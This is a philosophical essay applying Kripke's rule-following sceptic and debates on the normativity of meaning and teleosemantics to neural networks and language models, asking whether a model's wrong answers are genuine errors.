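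Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about Jones. People may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, but a slip is acceptable if she still seems to be using the same procedure as everyone else. This way of talking helps people decide, for example, which grocers they can trust to count apples.

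The network does surprisingly well by this test. It gets 3,249 simple sums right, and its answer of 115 is what someone would get by forgetting to carry. Teachers who saw only its answers might well say that it means addition and has made a slip, though they would probably change their minds if it dropped the carry in every larger sum.

Kripke's answer has two difficulties. First, if there are no facts about which rules people follow, it is unclear how there can be a fact about whether someone has complied with the conditions for saying that Jones means addition. The second is specific to AI models. A community keeps correcting its speakers, but a model under test, as Barman and colleagues point out, is judged only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgments about particular cases.

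Some philosophers respond that meaning can't be explained in other terms. According to John McDowell, Jones doesn't have to interpret "plus" before she can use it, because her upbringing has made her part of a practice of adding. That may be right about Jones, but it assumes that she can mean something, and it is in doubt whether the network can.

### Does it help to open the network?

Even Kripke's community test mentions procedure, and right answers are poor evidence of procedure. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* reports that OpenAI's o1-mini, now an old model, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got 69.2% right when it multiplied six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass her exam without anyone checking whether she could do the longer ones, because her written work would show her teacher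 that she used the right method. A model's written steps are weaker evidence, since they are only more output, so the post suggests looking inside the model instead.

By 2023, researchers had found that fairly simple networks trained on modular addition settle on an algorithm that people can identify, and that networks of similar design can settle on different algorithms. Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12.

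One way to add on a clock is to treat numbers as angles. If the clock has $n$ hours, the number $a$ corresponds to a hand turned through $\theta_a = 2\pi a/n$. To add $b$, one turns the hand further, through $\theta_b$. A network that represents the sines and cosines of the two angles can find where the hand ends up by multiplying and adding them, for instance with the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

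and the matching one for the sine. It needs no separate step for starting again after 12, because a hand that has turned through 14 hours points to 2. Nor does it need a stored answer for each pair.

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, though, because every sum can be tested. A 12-hour clock allows only 144 sums, and if a network gets them all right, there is no untested sum on which it could turn out to be quadding. Ordinary addition has infinitely many sums, so some will always be untested.

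The evidence from language models is more mixed. Barman and colleagues cite research suggesting that these models, too, represent numbers by features that repeat, such as the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 (the last digit) or 100. But they also cite a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and others, which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm.

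Barman and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a model's activations, on Llama-3.2-1B at the point where the model is about to answer. After the model had ordinary further training on sums, the probe identified the last digit of the first number 87.0% of the time and of the second 98.1% of the time, but the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The model writes its answer from the left, so it may not work out the last digit until later. With extra training on numerical features, the figure for the sum rose to 84.8%. Yet this version got only 26.65% of sums right with numbers one or two digits longer than those it was trained on, and 0.10% with numbers three or four digits longer. Having information about the sum in its activations wasn't enough for the model to add longer numbers reliably. Barman and colleagues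 acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate trouble with adding long numbers from trouble with representing them.

### One cause behind many answers

In 1990, the philosopher of mind Martin Davies distinguished three ways a system can relate to a rule, which differ in what happens inside the system. It can merely conform to the rule, know it tacitly, or represent it explicitly, as a program with a written rule book does. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the answers that fit the rule have a common cause inside it, which Davies describes as "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this account to language models.

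Of the network's 3,249 training sums, 1,341 require a carry from the units column. A stored table would have a separate entry for each of these sums, while a network that adds by columns might have one part that supplies the carry for all of them. Researchers can tell which they are dealing with by intervening. Changing one entry in a table would change one answer. Disabling the carrying part should change the answer to 19 + 19 to 28 and make the other 1,340 sums wrong in the same way. If that happens, there is good reason to say that the network carries, and not only that its answers are consistent with carrying.

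Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He thought tacit knowledge required inputs with a shared meaning to also share a physical property that sends them all down the same causal path, but in a neural network "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that it is enough for similar inputs to produce similar activity, as they do in current language models. Her main evidence is an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a few of a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to reworded prompts, which suggests a common cause, though Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Her weaker condition also makes tacit knowledge a matter of degree, since activity can be more or less similar.

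In discussing tacit knowledge, the philosopher W. V. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the set that guides someone, if several sets describe her behaviour equally well. Davies can reply that it is the set that matches the causes of her behaviour. But this reply doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic. Suppose the makers find a part that supplies the carry in all 1,341 sums but stays inactive when the network receives 68 + 57. They could say that the part computes the carry and failed here. The sceptic could say that it computes a different function, "carry if both terms are below 57", and computed it correctly. No measurement could decide between these descriptions, because both fit every activation and every output.

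Examining a network's internals can still provide evidence against quus. Suppose a second network gives the right sum for every pair of numbers its input can hold. The sceptic may say that it is quadding, and that its answers would differ from addition only for numbers too long to enter. If nothing in the network checks how large the numbers are, his hypothesis draws a distinction that corresponds to nothing inside it. Lewis made the same point about Jones, in whom he found no intention to do different things in different cases. Researchers can check for such a difference in a network. But for the network that answered 115, the check supports the sceptic, because something in its weights does treat 68 + 57 differently from the sums it was trained on.

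Whether the carrying part failed depends on what the part is for, as well as what it does. Its causal structure doesn't determine what it is for, though the history of how training produced it might.

### Symmetry as a guide

A different approach is to restrict which functions count as candidates. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) does this for functions that turn one list into another. (This Lewis is Owen Lewis, not the philosopher.) The paper starts with a version of Kripke's puzzle. If all we know about a function is that it turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], why should we expect it to turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2], as reversing would, rather than leave it unchanged?

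Their answer uses two conditions. One is that the function doesn't depend on what the elements are, so if it turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it also turns [2, 4] into [4, 2]. The other, filter equivariance, is that it makes no difference whether one removes elements before or after applying the function:

$$f(\text{filter}_\phi\, xs) = \text{filter}_\phi\, f(xs)$$

Here $xs$ is any list, and $\text{filter}_\phi$ keeps the elements that pass some test $\phi$, such as being even.

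Under these conditions, the single example determines the output for the longer list. Removing one element at a time from [2, 4, 3] leaves [2, 4], [2, 3] and [4, 3], which the function must turn into [4, 2], [3, 2] and [3, 4]. The number 3 comes first in both output lists that contain it, so it must come first in the full answer. Once 3 is removed from these lists, 4 comes first in both lists that still contain it, so 2 comes last and the answer is [3, 4, 2]. The sceptic's alternative fails because removing 4 from its output [2, 4, 3] gives [2, 3], but the known example requires [3, 2].

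Lewis and colleagues prove that, for lists of any length, a function that satisfies both conditions and doesn't change the length of lists must either reverse them or leave them unchanged.

This result doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, and Lewis and colleagues don't claim it does. The sceptic can suggest that the function satisfies the conditions only for lists of fewer than 57 elements. The result also doesn't cover the addition network, because in column addition each digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the next column, which breaks filter equivariance. Lewis and colleagues hope a more general version could handle such cases.

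The result would mean more for a network whose architecture forced it to satisfy both conditions at every length, because no setting of its weights could then produce the sceptic's function. Its structure would determine how it went on from one example. Lewis and colleagues leave building such networks to future work. Even if such a network were built, its engineers would have chosen the conditions because they already knew what sort of function they wanted.

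### Testing for rules

In October 2026, Barman and colleagues proposed changing how language models are evaluated in response to Kripke. Benchmarks usually measure whether a model gives right answers to new questions. Since a finite set of right answers always fits more than one rule, Barman and colleagues want tests of two abilities that help extend a rule: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

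The main test of abstraction uses 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. The model first solves the laboratory problem directly. Separately, it writes a formula for Janet's problem, $(a - b - c)d$, and applies that formula to the laboratory's numbers.

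Two models with similar accuracy on direct answers differed much more on this test. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the problems directly and 86.9% using its own formula, while the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% and 72.0%. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula, it got 181 right with the ordinary numbers but only 90 when the researchers greatly extended the range of the numbers.

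Barman and colleagues tested recursion with column-by-column addition. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit totals right, but its score fell to 39% with 35-digit numbers, although the rule was the same. The models they name are older open ones, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

Such tests seem more informative than a single score, because they can show whether a model failed to find a rule or failed to apply it. They are less closely connected to Kripke's argument than the proposal suggests. His argument doesn't predict how anyone will answer, although Barman and colleagues write that a model's collapse on longer numbers is what "the plus/quus problem predicts". The argument would apply equally to a model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly, and to Jones, who answered 125. A model's collapse shows that its behaviour departs from addition, but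 not that there was no fact about which rule it was following.

The new tests are also finite, so even if a model wrote $(a - b - c)d$ and applied it correctly a thousand times, the sceptic could still ask what it meant by the minus sign. Barman and colleagues defend abstraction and recursion on the practical grounds that these let a finite education support stable rules. They chose arithmetic and geometry because researchers can specify the correct extension of each rule independently of the model. The tests therefore measure how far a model keeps to a rule the researchers selected, which may or may not be the model's own.

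## Does "incorrect" mean "ought to have done otherwise"?

Kripke objected to explaining meaning by dispositions partly because they concern what Jones will answer, not what she should answer. This objection assumes that what someone means by a word determines how she should use it. If so, anyone who grants that the network means addition and calls its answer of 115 incorrect is also claiming that it ought to have answered something else. If not, "incorrect" may describe the answer without criticizing it, as "odd" and "three digits long" do.

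Suppose a chatbot writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to three people. A tourist asked what the capital of Australia is. A teacher asked for a false sentence for a true-or-false quiz. A novelist asked for a scene with a boastful traveller who gets his facts wrong, and the traveller speaks the line. The sentence is false in all three cases, but only the answer to the tourist looks like a mistake. If falsehood alone meant that the chatbot ought to have done otherwise, all three would look like mistakes.

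### From "correct" to "ought"

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, started from the undisputed point that "green", if it means green, applies correctly only to green things. He inferred that the word's meaning implies "a whole set of normative truths about my behaviour with that expression". Earlier in the paper he had described such truths as being about how a speaker ought to apply a word if she is to apply it in accord with its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the inference "the simple argument" and states it without that "if":

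- If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- Therefore, if "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

In this debate, applying a word means using it in an assertion to attribute a property to something. Someone who asks "Is it green?" uses the word "green" but doesn't apply it.

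Taken literally, the conclusion requires a speaker to call every green thing in the world green, which nobody could do. The philosopher Daniel Whiting therefore proposed in 2007 that she ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi replied that this version forbids nothing, because if a thing is red, it implies only that she has no duty to call it green, not that she has a duty to refrain. Whiting later put the rule in terms of permission, so that she may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. This forbids her to call a red thing green but does not require her to call every green thing green.

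### Sorting without obligation

Hattiangadi accepts the first statement but denies that the second follows, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. On their view, correctness only sorts applications into two kinds, such as the true and the false, and any "ought" needs a further premise, for instance that the speaker wants to tell the truth or make herself understood. Similarly, if it is raining and she wants to stay dry, she should take an umbrella, but that doesn't make rain normative.

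Some defenders reply that "correct" is simply a normative word, but Glüer and Wikforss point out that dictionaries list both normative and non-normative uses. A subtler reply draws on a distinction Gideon Rosen makes. Someone who calls a performance of the Moonlight Sonata correct is saying more than that the pianist played certain notes. They are saying that her performance has whatever feature makes a performance of that piece correct. Similarly, someone who calls an application of "green" correct might be saying more than that it is true.

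Glüer and Wikforss answer that the two notions of correctness would sort every application of "green" in the same way, so defenders of the normative notion have to show that a theory of meaning needs it. (They co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the debate, which may be why the entry places the burden of proof on those defenders.) As a matter of method, this seems fair to me only if the non-normative notion is simpler, and it is, because everyone already accepts the sorting.

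Boghossian no longer holds that "correct" implies "ought". In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* (2022), he argues that if Jones means addition by "+", it is correct for her to say "68 + 57 = 125", but if she wants to mislead her audience, she ought to say something else. He still counts correctness as normative, because to call something correct is to evaluate it against a standard, even without saying what anyone ought to do. For example, he thinks a false belief is defective even if, given misleading evidence, the believer ought to have formed it.

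On this third position, an output could fall short without breaking any rule. But Boghossian's example is a belief, and he argues elsewhere in the same essay that the norms here come from belief, not from what is believed. People can also hope or desire that something is so, and different norms, if any, apply to those attitudes. The teacher's quiz sentence suggests that sentences are like hopes in this respect. It is false but not defective, because the quiz needed a false sentence.

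### Obligations that give way

In *What is the Normativity of Meaning?* (2016), Whiting agrees that people should sometimes say false things, such as calling a blue object red if that were the only way to save their children's lives. He thinks other considerations can outweigh the obligation not to say them, so the parent's lie doesn't show that there was no obligation.

Hattiangadi objects that even an obligation of this kind doesn't disappear just because someone doesn't feel like meeting it. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house still has some obligation to help, even if she would rather stay in bed. But Hattiangadi thinks a speaker has no obligation to apply "green" correctly if neither she nor her listener cares whether she tells the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Whiting replies that a speaker who misapplies the word in this case still violates an obligation,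 though not a serious one, and that others could criticise her for it. Claudine Verheggen doubts that such criticism would have anything to do with meaning. The speaker chose the word because of what she means by it, so her command of the language isn't at fault.

Verheggen proposes a compromise, that what a word means always bears on how to use it, whatever the speaker wants to say, whereas rain gives people a reason to do something only if they have certain wishes. A speaker should say "green" to tell the truth about the colour of grass, and something else to lie about it. The Encyclopedia replies that she might not care whether what she says is correct, just as she might not care about getting wet. Even if Verheggen is right, what the speaker should say still depends on what she wants.

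In *Normativity and correctness* (2008), Andrei Buleandra argues that Hattiangadi is attacking a view Kripke and others never held, that speaking meaningfully requires speaking truthfully. He also argues that she overlooks an important class of semantic rules, whose defenders want to distinguish using a word truly from using it in accordance with its meaning.

### Using the wrong word

Whiting discusses two speakers who seem to show the difference. Bekki sees a male cat, mistakes it for a female fox and calls it a vixen. Mike sees a female fox, mistakes it for a male cat and also calls it a vixen. Bekki's statement is false and Mike's is true, yet Mike seems to be the one who misused the word.

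Whiting doesn't think this calls for a separate rule. He compares Bekki to Harry, a chess player with dust in his eye who mistakes a rook for a bishop and moves it diagonally. Harry has broken the rule about rooks, perhaps blamelessly. Nobody would rewrite the rule to cover whatever a player believes to be a rook. Likewise, Bekki breaks the rule for "vixen" because she is wrong about the animal. Mike conforms to the rule by luck, but people can still criticise him, because his own beliefs implied that he was breaking it.

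Honkasalo (2025), in *Linguistic Mistakes and Semantic Rules*, thinks misusing a word is a real kind of mistake but that no rule of meaning explains it. His main example is John, who thinks "vixen" means any fox and talks about "a male vixen". Indrek Reiland had suggested that speakers are permitted to use "vixen" only when thinking about the property of being a female fox. But even if John also happened to be thinking about female foxes, he would still have picked the wrong word.

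Honkasalo proposes instead that a speaker misuses an expression if and only if she tries to use it for something that it isn't for. "Vixen" is for talking about female foxes, so John misused it when he tried to use it for foxes of either sex. The definition also covers slips of the tongue, where the speaker knows what the word means. A newsreader who reports the discovery of the Higgs boson with only a rough idea of what that is doesn't misuse the term under this definition.

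John should have said "fox", but only because of what he was trying to say. This is the ordinary "should" that connects means with ends, as in "someone who wants to drive in a nail should pick up a hammer". Honkasalo thinks a word's meaning determines what a speaker can do with it, but not what she should do. Whiting had already made a similar objection to several attempts to define use in accordance with meaning, so the two agree that a mismatch between words and intentions doesn't make meaning normative.

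The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot describes a fox in a photograph as "a vixen guarding his territory". It may have used the wrong word for the animal or mistaken its sex. With John, which mistake he made depends on what he was trying to say. The chatbot can have misused "vixen" in Honkasalo's sense only if it was trying to say something, and the sentence alone doesn't establish that it was.

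### Three false sentences about Sydney

Nothing suggests that the chatbot used "Sydney" as a name for Canberra in any of its three replies, so misuse of words can't explain why only the tourist's answer looks like a mistake.

Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss would have to explain it by people's aims. All three sentences are incorrect in the same sense, but the tourist wanted the truth, the teacher wanted a falsehood and the novelist wanted a line that suited the traveller. The teacher's case is good evidence for this explanation. If the chatbot had given the teacher "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the reply would have failed even though the sentence was correct. An obligation to speak truly can't explain that failure, although Whiting could attribute it to another norm, such as one about following instructions.

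The drawback is that these are the users' aims. When Jones gives a wrong total, she usually wanted the right one, so her own aim makes the answer a mistake. Unless the chatbot also has its own aim, its answer to the tourist is a mistake only by a standard that others impose, like the reading of a thermometer that is three degrees off.

Whiting could say that the chatbot violated an obligation every time, but that the teacher's and the novelist's requests outweighed it. That reply works for the parent who lies to save her children, but it is much less plausible for a quiz, where nobody is deceiving anyone and there seems to be no obligation to outweigh.

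He has a better reply, because his rule covers only the application of words. In a note, he suggests that someone who merely supposes that a thing is red is only doing something as if applying "red" to it. One could extend this to the quiz and the story. The chatbot doesn't put the quiz sentence forward as true, and only the fictional traveller asserts the line in the story. The rule would then apply only to the tourist's answer, the one that looks like a mistake.

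But the words mean the same thing in all three replies, so if only the tourist's answer breaks a rule, the difference must come from the act of asserting. Whiting's opponents will say that the rule therefore belongs to assertion and not to meaning, like Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert only what one knows. Whiting thinks the norms of meaning and assertion are two aspects of the same thing, since a word has its meaning partly because the norm governs its use. The three replies don't refute him, but they show that even on his view, a false output breaks a rule only if the chatbot asserted it. It is disputed whether a chatbot can take on the commitments that assertion involves.

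### What a causal theorist can accept

Here, a causal theorist is someone who thinks that the only facts about a model's behaviour are facts about data, weights, activations and inputs. If correctness carries no obligation, she can agree that 115 is an incorrect answer to 68 + 57 and still deny that the network broke any rule. Similarly, a botanist can classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous without thinking that the poisonous ones have broken a rule.

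She still has to explain what makes the answer incorrect. An output can be true or false only if it means something, and the sceptic's question about plus and quus was what determines meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the problem of error has little to do with "ought". The problem is how someone could misapply a word if her dispositions determine what she means by it, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that meaning creates no obligations.

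She can judge the chatbot's sentences by what they mean in English. On the view that Reiland defends, John can't change what the English word "vixen" means just by meaning something else by it. Likewise, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false in English whatever happens inside the chatbot. That makes the sentence incorrect, but by a standard that comes from English speakers. To show that the chatbot itself was wrong about Australia's capital, she would need to find an internal state that represents Sydney as the capital and explain what makes it represent that.

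## Can training give internal states a function they can fail to perform?

A chatbot's internal state can't represent Sydney as the capital of Australia just by indicating a fact, because Sydney isn't the capital. Smoke indicates fire but never misrepresents it. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of indication in 1981. On his definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, the probability that it is so is 1, so no state can carry false information.

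Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan, Dretske and Karen Neander developed from the 1980s on, adds a role for history, starting with biological functions. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they still exist because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function. A heart in cardiac arrest still has that function, because its history hasn't changed, but it is failing to perform it.

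Internal states can have selected functions too. Suppose certain neurons fired in ancestral frogs when flies passed, the frogs then snapped and ate, and frogs with such neurons left more offspring. The function of those neurons is then to carry information about flies. If they fire at a speck of dirt in a frog today, they misrepresent the dirt as a fly. Whether this is an error depends only on what happened to the frog's ancestors and what is in front of it now, not on anyone judging the frog or wanting anything from it.

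A neural network has no ancestors in this sense, but Dretske gave learning a similar role. On his account, what a state represents depends on the information it carried when the animal finished learning to use it. If the same state later occurs without that information, it is false.

### Weight updates as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training a language model is a form of selection. Weight settings that lower the loss tend to stay, as traits that increase fitness do, so a setting's function is to help lower the loss. They think the representations are in the activations, which last only while the model processes an input. The weights would then be like a frog's genes, and the activations like the firing of its neurons.

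Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random, while the updates of gradient descent are not. They argue that this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because natural selection and gradient descent both create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

They seem right about randomness. A selected function requires only that something is there because of what it does, and the training program calculates each change to a weight from its effect on the loss. But a mutation spreads only after it has helped some animal, whereas the program changes a weight because a calculation predicts that the change will help. This further difference probably matters little by the end of training, when thousands of later updates have left a weight roughly unchanged because its value was already working.

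It is harder to explain how the loss could make internal states about things in the world. If every useful weight has the function of lowering the loss, that function doesn't determine which activations are about Canberra, or whether any of them are about anything except text.

### Links to the world and a history of selection

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023; final journal version February 2026) sets two conditions for a model's states to be about the world. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

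They think the first condition is easy to meet, because the link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned about it from others. Similarly, a language model learns from text written by people who have dealt with the world. There is still some doubt, because as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

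For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. They imagine that judges compare pairs of a model's answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods, and that further training makes the preferred answers more probable. Training keeps internal states that carry information about the facts because they help the model produce preferred answers, so carrying that information becomes their function. Even a model that still invents things can have states with this function, as long as training selected them for it.

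Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should make the difference between states that are about something and states that aren't. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content. They also remark in a 2026 blog post that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do, which weakens Grindrod's premise that it is marginal.

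They argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sequences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions in the activations that mark a square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

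If training kept those states because tracking the board helps to predict moves, Nanda's intervention made the model misrepresent the board. Its state marks a disc as its own when, in the game the moves describe, the disc belongs to the other player. Coelho Mollo and Millière note, however, that games have explicit rules and clear boundaries, whereas ordinary text is messy and open-ended. They therefore expect pre-training on ordinary text to give internal states functions they can fail to perform only in limited domains.

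Grindrod doubts that pre-training on ordinary text gives a model's internal states a function they can fail to perform. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would plausibly learn to predict that language very well, although its states would have nothing to be about. The example shows that good prediction doesn't require states about the world, but not that a model trained on real text lacks them, because real text, unlike the artificial language, depends on what the world is like.

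### What each stage of training rewards

Williams suggests working out what counts as success for a model by asking which outcomes stabilised its behaviour. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard and nobody retrains the model. When asked for Poland's capital, the model answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people are likely to write, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

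According to Williams, pre-training gives a model the task of predicting how a text continues. It doesn't penalise a false continuation for being false, so a model trained on a corpus that usually names Sydney as Australia's capital can get a lower loss by copying the mistake. Fine-tuning with human ratings can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because raters mark some answers down for being false. The same output could therefore be a success for one model and a failure for another.

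A pre-trained model might still use true information to predict text. Williams imagines one continuing a passage by someone who knows little geography. It could start from a correct internal map of countries and capitals and then shift its answer away from the truth. If it gave "Sydney" as Australia's capital, the output would be false, but the map would be accurate and the prediction good. The output alone wouldn't show that the model had such a map.

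To find out, one would have to examine the activations. Williams is interested in structural correspondences, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. In some models, for example, roughly the same shift in activations leads from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and from "China" to "Beijing". But correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy by chance. Williams therefore counts a correspondence as representation only if the system exploits it and the system's success depends on how good the match is.

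A model's arrangement of countries and cities might match the actual capitals or only the pairs of words that often occur together. The two differ in a few cases. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, which may occur more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. Researchers could adjust the activations to match one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment helps the model more. Helping would have to mean producing more probable text if the model has had only pre-training, and giving more true answers if raters have trained it towards the truth.

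Yida Chen and colleagues came close to such a test in 2023. They pushed two models' activations away from a city's correct latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the country it was in. But both models had only been pre-trained, and the researchers scored their answers by whether they were true. They also didn't test whether a match with word pairs would have mattered more, so the experiment leaves Williams's question open.

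### The capital or the raters' opinion of it

Fine-tuning connects a model with people's ratings rather than with the things its words refer to, such as Canberra. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that, if representation requires a selection history, the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and ratings. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that have no language and whose states helped them to feed and flee, whereas language models depend on human raters for their connection to the world.

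A defender can reply that the facts explain the ratings. Raters prefer "Canberra" because they have learned that it is Australia's capital, and they could learn this because it is true. The facts act through people, but that needn't matter, because selection always works through intermediate causes. A fly affects a frog only through the light that reaches the frog's eye, but it doesn't follow that the frog represents light.

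But the comparison fails when the frog or the chatbot makes a mistake. A frog that swallows dirt gets no nourishment, whatever its eyes registered, while a chatbot that repeats a misconception its raters share still gets the reward. Because the reward depends on what the raters believe, even when they are wrong, the objection seems strong for any topic on which they are often wrong. It is much weaker where a program checks a sum or runs code, because the reward then depends on the actual result.

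Even where the objection succeeds, internal states can still be in error. If a state's function is to match raters' beliefs, it is false when it doesn't match them. "Sydney" would still be wrong as long as the raters knew that Australia's capital is Canberra, but a misconception that they all shared would count as correct.

### What exactly was selected?

Biologists and philosophers can agree on an animal's history and still disagree about what its states represent. Neander held that a toad's state represents something small, dark and moving, because toads with states that respond to such things were better at catching flies. Under Nicholas Shea's theory, which Williams follows, the state represents a fly or a nutritious object, because the habit of snapping at small dark things would not have lasted if those things hadn't been food. The choice between these accounts determines whether the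 toad has made an error when it responds to a drifting speck of dirt. Its state is false on Shea's account but true on Neander's, because the speck is small, dark and moving, even though it isn't edible.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific theories, which have to explain behaviour. That is reasonable for a zoologist who can explain the snapping either way, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a model's answer is a mistake, because it is a mistake under some of the competing descriptions and not under others.

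The network that answered 115 to 68 + 57 is a better case for the theory. Suppose again that one part of the network supplies the carry in the training sums but stays inactive for 68 + 57. Training kept this part because it supplied a carry when the units came to ten or more. The units in 68 + 57 come to 15, so the part failed to do what training had kept it for. This would be true even if the makers wanted a model of pupils' mistakes and were pleased with 115.

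A Kripkean sceptic will say that training gave the part the function of carrying only when both terms are below 57. But every training sum met that condition, so the condition made no difference to the loss and doesn't help explain why training kept the part. Similarly, all the flies that helped frogs' fly-detecting neurons spread lived in the past, but their dates don't explain why the neurons spread, and nobody concludes that frogs represent only past flies. Unlike David Lewis's appeal to naturalness, this reply relies on what caused training to keep the part. It may not persuade the sceptic, who can point out that training never rewarded carrying with larger terms either.

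The reply also requires the network to have such a part. If it had stored its 3,249 answers separately, training would have kept each entry only because it gave the answer to one sum. No entry would have a function concerning 68 + 57, so answering 115 would not be a failure of anything in the network. On this theory, then, whether the network made an error depends on how it works inside, not only on its outputs.

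### The same weights with no history

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living man. Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt this to language models. One model is pre-trained and fine-tuned in the usual way. Another has not been trained on any data, but its random starting weights happen to be identical to the trained model's, so it would answer every question in the same way.

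They conclude that the untrained model's states represent nothing. Without a history of selection, they say, there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even a little fine-tuning would start to give its states functions. In a variant, the second model is only pre-trained but by luck ends up with the same weights as the fully trained one. Its states then have whatever functions pre-training can give them, but lack those the other model's states got from fine-tuning.

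It follows that two files could be identical in every digit while only one produced mistakes. (An ordinary copy of a model is different, because its weights result from the original's training.) A causal theorist can accept this, since a training history consists of causal facts, but she couldn't find the error by reading the weights and activations alone.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes replacing etiological functions, which come from causal history, with "deployment functions". A system has the function of answering factual questions if people design, deploy or use it for that, whatever its training rewarded. A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to that task, even if nobody knows the part exists. For instance, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans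 didn't know this, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because the plates helped the concrete do its job.

On this view, the untrained duplicate can misrepresent things as soon as someone uses it to answer tourists' questions. This also fits the practice of researchers who look inside models. They usually want to know why a model fails at what people use it for now, and an old training objective may have little to do with that.

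But with deployment functions, whether a part has failed again depends on people's purposes. If the makers use the addition network to model pupils' mistakes, a part that omits the carry in 68 + 57 contributes to that use and has not failed. The standard would now apply to the network's inner parts as well as its answers, but an error would still be no more the network's own than a wrong reading is a thermometer's.

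The blog post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* looks for a standard in the artefact itself. Some devices have mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and so keep a state tied to the same thing. That thing determines what it would mean for the device to be broken or fooled, even if no designer thought about it. This account may suit systems that monitor and adjust themselves, but the addition network has no mechanism to correct a wrong total.

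### Sentences with a history of their own

Grindrod thinks that people who want to know whether a model's outputs mean anything should look at theories of language rather than theories of mind. He takes one such theory from Millikan, who explains the functions of words much as she explains the functions of hearts. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence gets this function from its lineage, not from the speaker's state of mind, and can fail to perform it.

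If an ant crawling over a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", the marks mean nothing, because the history of those words doesn't explain why the ant made them. That history does help explain a language model's output, since the model learned from a vast record of people using words for particular purposes. Grindrod doubts that it helps explain the output of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before, because such a program captures too little of what leads people to use a word.

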